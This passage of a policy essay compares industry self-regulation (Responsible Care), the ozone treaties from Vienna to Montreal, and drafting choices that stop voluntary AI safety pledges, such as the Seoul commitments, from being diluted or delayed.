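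In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities were required to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996, weighting 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. For each facility, they estimated what a typical plant of that size and type would emit, then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

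Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members also cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The safest reading is that membership didn't speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

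The study covers routine emissions but not accidents, which the codes also addressed. Members may also have reported more carefully, and so appeared to pollute more at the start. Still, the programme looks a lot like the Seoul commitments, under which companies also judge themselves.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the American nuclear industry's self-inspection body, which twice passed its findings to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. An industry can't easily impose them itself, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other.

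Verification isn't enough to bring a rule into force, however. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a working monitoring network and still lacks ratifications.

### Do voluntary pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

People who think pledges prepare the way for binding rules can point to California, which made companies' existing frameworks compulsory. Companies had already used these frameworks, so legislators knew the requirement was feasible and roughly what to ask for. A pledge can also lead companies to support regulation, because those that bear its costs want their rivals to bear them too. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the chemical company DuPont used its own environmental measures to encourage rules that raised rivals' costs.

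The same article gives an opposing example, in which the trade association behind Responsible Care used voluntary improvements to discourage new regulation. If companies can show some progress, a legislator has less reason to put political effort into a bill. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue more generally in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that soft and hard law can work against each other, because states that dislike a binding rule may promote a soft one to undermine it. A voluntary system can also persist inside a statute. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulation and leaves companies considerable discretion in interpreting their duties.

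Either view is hard to test because nobody knows what would have happened without the pledges. More than three years after the White House commitments of 2023, Congress has passed no equivalent law. But the House also voted in 2025 to block state AI laws, so the companies' promises seem unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

The state laws suggest that both sides are partly right. Pledges helped turn the promise to publish a framework into law, but the ban on dangerous releases, which no company had accepted without an escape clause, was dropped.

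Outside pressure probably decides which effect is stronger. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction without a new law. By 2002, two years after the critical study, the industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

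### From Vienna to Montreal in thirty months

The ozone agreements are the standard example of a vague promise that quickly became strict. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required states to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research, but it didn't require any cuts. The conference that adopted it also asked for talks on a protocol, to finish in 1987 if possible.

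Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, 45 months after the Vienna Convention was adopted. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

Several things made this possible:

- Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments didn't wait for proof that CFCs had caused it, but the discovery made delay look reckless.
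- A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont, the largest, accounted for about a quarter of world output and came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected to be able to sell substitutes.
- American producers faced domestic regulation anyway, so they preferred rules that also covered their foreign competitors.
- Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside the protocol. Joining therefore became the way to keep a market, whereas in an arms race restraint means losing ground.
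- Poorer countries got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund to help them pay for the change.

The Montreal Protocol also let its members tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule bound every member without further ratification. By 1992, members had replaced the target of halving CFCs by 1998 with one of ending production in richer countries by 1996.

Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol achieved much. They cite economists who found that it mostly wrote down reductions polluters were already prepared to make, and add that most of the cutbacks came before ratification. This criticism is fair for the first targets but much less convincing for the complete phase-out that followed. The sequence fits their theory quite well, since the deep cuts came in a treaty that had trade penalties from the start.

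Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no harmless substitute to sell. An import ban would do little against a model that anyone can download.

### Drafting against dilution

Each explanation suggests something that drafters could write into a pledge, and every suggestion has a cost.

- Against vagueness, use fixed dates and numbers. "By 1 March 2028" is much harder to reinterpret than "in due course". But numbers go out of date, and precision can favour large companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that more prescriptive rules require the regulator to know more about the industry, while companies have the expertise and lawyers to shape the wording and litigate over it.
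- Against missing powers, name the law that will enforce the promise, or the date by which a bill will appear. Leaders who have to do this may promise less. They may also stretch an old law, as critics accuse the Commerce Department of doing with export controls.
- Against quiet redrafting, publish every draft with a list of changes and the reasons for them, along with a record of meetings. The objection is that negotiators make concessions more easily in private, so the real bargaining may move to conversations that nobody records.
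- Against a change of government, put the duty in a statute, or tie it to a benefit that the other side can withdraw, as in the data-transfer deal. This also protects bad rules from voters who have elected someone to change them.
- Against the fear of rivals, delay the duty until enough competitors have accepted it. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of CFC consumption. Such a clause reassures those who join first but lets large holdouts block everyone. A share of the market is still safer than a list of named countries like the test ban's.
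- Against promises that nobody can check, name a checker that the promising party neither chooses nor pays, and specify its access and minimum staff. Few people outside the companies can test a frontier model well, so the checker would probably hire from the industry it inspects. It would also hold secrets worth stealing.

Drafters can also make a duty begin automatically if talks fail. The Seoul ministers, for instance, could have written, "If we have not agreed shared thresholds by 10 February 2025, each of us will require developers to submit new frontier models for government testing before release." The text they adopted set no consequence for governments that had done nothing by that date.

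A default of this kind changes who benefits from delay, but this is also its weakness, because a government that likes the default has a reason to let the talks fail. A government that dislikes it may refuse to sign. Legislators can also postpone the date, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.
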